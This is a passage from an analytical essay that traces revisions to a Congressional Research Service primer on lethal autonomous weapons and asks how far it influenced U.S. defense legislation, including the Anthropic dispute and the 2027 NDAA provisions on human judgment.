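The only substantive addition is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department issued on November 9, 2023. Sayler left it out of the February 2024 and January 2025 versions and added it in March 2026, with a count of 58 supporting states that was then 16 months old. No outside event explains the delay of more than two years. The declaration matters because it is a U.S. initiative, while the rest of the section mostly covers proposals from others.

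### The questions for Congress

The first version ended with four questions about adversaries' development of LAWS, ethics, the U.S. role in the UN talks, and whether existing reviews and legal standards would be sufficient "if the United States chooses to develop LAWS". In November 2022 Sayler added questions about restrictions on the Pentagon, investment in "counter-autonomy capabilities", and how far, if at all, the United States should "initiate or accelerate" its own development.

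In March 2026 Sayler changed "initiate or accelerate" to "slow or accelerate". A country can only slow a program that it already has, so the new wording seems to imply that some development is under way. Sayler also removed the condition "if the United States chooses to develop LAWS" from the question about reviews. Both edits fit the new summary, which no longer includes the statement that the United States does not have these weapons. In that summary, however, the United States still "may be compelled to develop the systems" if its competitors do, which suggests that development has not started.

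Sayler also expanded the question about restrictions, adding the example of limits on using LAWS "without human involvement". The likely reason is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which a month earlier had led Trump to order federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The same version lists Sayler's Insight on the dispute as further reading.

The primer dropped its question about the UN talks at the same time. The question had asked whether the United States should support the status quo, propose a political declaration, or advocate regulation or a ban. The State Department had already issued a declaration by then, which made part of the question obsolete, and Sayler may also have needed the space. But the choice between the status quo and regulation was still open. The reading list also no longer includes the companion brief, which is CRS's fuller account of the talks.

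Eight months later, the treaty's members met in Geneva to consider whether to open negotiations on new rules. Le Poidevin (2026), in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, reported that both countries looked set to oppose negotiating binding rules. The talks work by consensus, as Sayler notes in every version, so U.S. opposition could block negotiations. The 2025 primer included a question that members of Congress could have used to ask about that position, but the current version does not.

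## What the congressional record shows about the primer's influence

The primer probably helps members of Congress and their staff understand the directive. It is short, neutral, fairly current and written for them, while much of the other commentary comes from people who helped write the directive or who want a ban. Someone on the armed services committees' staffs has very likely read the primer, but it is much harder to show that it affected what Congress did.

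### Who cites the primer

The most direct evidence of influence would be a hearing, committee report, letter or floor speech that cites IF11150 or Sayler, so the best test would be a full search of those records. Finding no citation would be only weak evidence against influence. A careful staffer who learned the policy from the primer would still cite the directive, because that is the official text. CRS also advises individual offices in confidence, so Sayler could have helped the drafters of a bill without leaving any public trace.

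At least one publication that covers Congress, Air & Space Forces Magazine, cited the primer by name in an article on the House plan to extend the directive to targeting software. The article calls the primer a 2025 report, although CRS had published a newer version at least two months earlier.

DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* does not mention CRS, but it describes LAWS as "a special class of weapons" that find and destroy targets "without manual human control", which is very close to the primer's opening definition. The reporter may have taken this description from the primer or from another article that drew on it. Congressional staff presumably read outlets like DefenseScoop, so some may know Sayler's account of the policy without having read the primer.

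### Three reporting laws

Before 2026, Congress mostly responded to the directive by asking for information about it. Three consecutive defense laws did this. Sayler's Insight on the Anthropic dispute, published by the Congressional Research Service, summarizes the first two:

- Section 251 of the 2024 NDAA requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, describe the change and explain the reasons for it.
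- Section 1066 of the 2025 NDAA requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of LAWS by the United States.
- Section 1061 of the 2026 NDAA requires notice within 30 days whenever the Pentagon issues a waiver under the directive.

The text of the third law is in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, under the title *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. A waiver notice must identify the weapon, give the rationale and state how long the Pentagon expects the waiver to last. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. The requirement also covers "any successor directive", so it would still apply if the directive were rewritten. The same section requires the yearly reports on LAWS to cover legal reviews.

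The primer is older than all three laws, so it could have informed the people who drafted them. But the visible influence runs from Congress to the primer, since Sayler added each law only after Congress had acted. Congress had passed the 2024 NDAA by December 14, 2023 (Harris, *Congress passed the FY24 defense policy bill*, 2023), seven weeks before the first version of the primer to mention the new requirement. The Senate gave the 2026 NDAA final approval on December 17, 2025 (Roll Call, *Senate clears fiscal 2026 NDAA*, 2025), three months before Sayler added the waiver notices.

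The primer may also have influenced Congress, but two of the laws have other plausible explanations. Congress asked for notice of changes to the directive in the same year that the Pentagon reissued it, and the reissue could easily have prompted the request. The primer had described the waiver for years before Congress asked to be told about waivers, so a staffer might have first learned of it there. But the waiver is also in the directive itself, and Human Rights Watch had publicly criticized it as a loophole in 2023.

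The wording of section 1066 is more suggestive of the primer's influence. It refers to "lethal autonomous weapon systems", which is the primer's term and does not come from the directive. A drafter working only from the directive would more naturally have written "autonomous weapon systems", and section 1061 uses the singular of that phrase when it lists what a waiver notice must contain. The term in section 1066 may have come from the primer, but this is weak evidence, because diplomats, campaigners and journalists also use the term and a drafter could have picked it up from any of them.

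### The Anthropic dispute

In 2026 Congress's interest moved from collecting information to setting rules. The change followed a public fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of four AI companies that had won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. The Pentagon wanted to use the companies' models for "all lawful purposes". According to the Congressional Research Service Insight, Anthropic refused to allow the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons might prove critical to national defense but that current AI systems were not reliable enough to power them.

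On February 27, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk and bar defense contractors from working with it. Anthropic went to court on March 9 and won a preliminary injunction on March 26, but Sayler writes that an appeals court decision on April 8 undid it.

The dispute gave members of Congress a reason to ask what the rules on autonomous weapons were, and Sayler wrote the Insight to explain them. But the dispute itself was about what a company may refuse to sell, which the directive does not address. The Pentagon was also not publicly known to be using Anthropic's model Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon.

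By April 21 the Insight also said that Congress could write the directive's requirements into law, require more notifications, or restrict funds for autonomous weapons or for particular uses of AI. These options are more concrete than the questions at the end of the primer. But the Insight describes sections 251 and 1066 without mentioning the notice of waivers in section 1061, which Sayler had added to the primer a month earlier. A member who read only the Insight could have proposed a notification requirement that already existed.

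### NSPM-11 and Senator Gallego's letter

*National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* (NSPM-11), which Trump signed on June 5, gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required yearly reviews to keep up with AI. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum also requires contracts that prevent vendors from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. This looks like a response to the Anthropic dispute. Yearly reviews could make the primer go out of date faster, since Sayler took almost four months to cover the 2023 reissue.

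Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week later. He worried that a rushed update would weaken testing or people's ability to exercise judgment, and asked six sets of questions, with answers due by June 26. The questions covered friendly fire, harm to civilians in host countries and what the Pentagon had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. He also asked whether adversaries might trigger an accident so that a host country would close its bases or airspace to U.S. forces.

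The letter is one of the few public documents in which a member of Congress discusses the directive in detail, and it contains no sign of the primer. Its footnotes cite the directive and NSPM-11. It uses the directive's terms, "autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems", and never the term "LAWS". Gallego describes the directive accurately, including its geographic limits on attacks, but the directive and the primer both cover those limits. Several of the letter's questions, such as the one about friendly fire caused by software that recommends targets, go well beyond the primer.

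A mistake shared by the letter and the primer would have been better evidence of the primer's influence. One example is the claim that all semi-autonomous weapons need senior-level review, which a reader could get from the primer but not from the directive. Gallego's letter does not include this claim, though his staff may still have started with the primer and then checked the directive.

Gallego had received no reply about a week after sending the letter, according to NOTUS. A Defense Department official did tell NOTUS in a statement that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This is wrong if "in the loop" has its usual meaning, as Sayler's Insight makes clear, but NOTUS printed the statement without correcting it. Three years after the reissue, CRS's clear explanation of this point had evidently not reached everyone in the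 debate.

### What the Senate committee would put into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the 2027 NDAA on June 10 by 18 votes to 9. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that it would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", and to design and use weapons so that people keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The first phrase comes from the directive. The committee would also write the directive's review process into law and spell out what covered systems need:

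- operators can supervise the system, and intervene or end its use of force;
- a fail-safe allows manual control;
- the system gives its controllers enough data to monitor it;
- it keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets;
- it operates in compliance with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

NOTUS reported that the bill falls short of detailing what human judgment would look like, while Liang sees it as an attempt to elaborate on a standard that has lacked a clear definition. Both have a point. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the bill defines "ultimate human responsibility" partly by whether a commander or operator can oversee the use of force, step in, or stop it. It does not define "appropriate levels" in the same way, but would make the Pentagon sort systems into two tiers by risk,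 with a required level of human judgment for each.

The definition could be stricter than the directive. Under the directive, the Pentagon may approve a weapon that nobody can supervise or recall after launch. Such a weapon would probably not meet the Senate's requirements if communications failed. Yet the primer gives lost or jammed communications as a reason a military might want LAWS. Much would depend on how the Pentagon interpreted the text. The committee doesn't intend a general ban, since it also urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

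The committee prohibited three uses of AI: decisions to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. Just Security notes that a bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin had the same three prohibitions. Her bill would have let the defense secretary waive the third one in extraordinary circumstances, if the weapon made no more errors than human operators doing a similar job, but the committee left that waiver out.

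It also calls for a database of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, although the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

Liang traces most of the language to a bill that Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on June 8, and substantial parts to one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. A second article in Small Wars Journal (2026) credits a Kelly amendment with codifying the directive and says it would "effectively override" the part of Trump's order aimed at speeding up deployment. That slightly overstates the effect, because NSPM-11 orders an update without dictating most of its content. The law would mainly limit what the Pentagon could put in that update.

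The Senate text is the best evidence of CRS influence on legislation. Sayler's Insight listed codifying the directive as an option seven weeks before the committee voted to do it. But this is evidence for the Insight's influence more than the primer's, and others were making the same proposal. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote to both armed services committees in June. Its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) objects that the phrase about human judgment is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, and asks the committees to fix this in the NDAA.

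The shared phrase is also weak evidence of the primer's influence. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" is the best-known line in the directive, and it would be strange to codify the policy without it. The committee's more original ideas, such as targeting records and a failure database, are not in the primer. Liang attributes the sudden interest in the Senate to unease about the Trump administration's changes to military AI policy, including a January order by Hegseth that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. That explanation is more convincing than the primer's influence, because CRS had already been publishing the primer for seven years.

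### How the House version differs

The House also wants stronger rules but would leave the Pentagon to write them. Section 1524, by Representative Sara Jacobs, would require the Pentagon to update the directive to address human responsibility and intervention, testing, training, risk, and the ability to audit systems afterward. Liang calls the House version sparer and more deferential to the Pentagon. It specifies the topics, while the Senate committee would specify many of the requirements. Another Jacobs provision would set up a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Section 1089 calls for doctrine on using "unmanned autonomous systems" but, according to Just Security, adds no particular safeguards beyond compliance with legal and safety requirements.

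The House text reaches further into planning than the Senate provisions, which cover autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting. The House would have the directive cover AI that supports or influences decisions about the use of force, including operational planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change". He said the Pentagon had used a lot of AI to plan strikes in the war with Iran, and that the House provision would mean governing those systems too. Sayler doesn't discuss targeting software in the primer, so it is an unlikely source for this idea.

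A future administration could not quietly drop a standard that Congress had put into law. But detailed rules can become obsolete, and Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology may be outdated after six months. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, was not especially worried about the coming update but still thought it would be useful for Congress to write the human role in decisions to use force into law.

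### Where the bill and the directive stand

The House passed its bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Eight days earlier, a motion to open debate on the Senate's version had received only 50 of the 60 votes it needed. Democrats were protesting the administration's handling of the Iran war, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, and the directive had little to do with the vote. Legis1, a site that tracks legislation, recorded no further steps toward a Senate debate by September 1.

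In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the House and Senate committee versions of the bill. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final law. The bill may still have been unfinished at the end of November. The Senate committee's version would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, and a November 30 Pentagon memo on the planned Autonomous Warfare Command allowed for the possibility that Congress would not pass the necessary legislation. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that officials planned to discuss the command's powers with Congress by December 31. It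 is normal for a National Defense Authorization Act to be late, and since fiscal year 1977 these acts have become law an average of 45 days into the fiscal year.

It is also unclear whether the Pentagon met the September 3 deadline for updating the directive. Vincent's article does not mention a new version, but the Pentagon could have issued one without much publicity. If it did, section 251 required Hegseth to tell the defense committees within 30 days what had changed and why. The committees could therefore already know about changes that the March 2026 primer does not cover.
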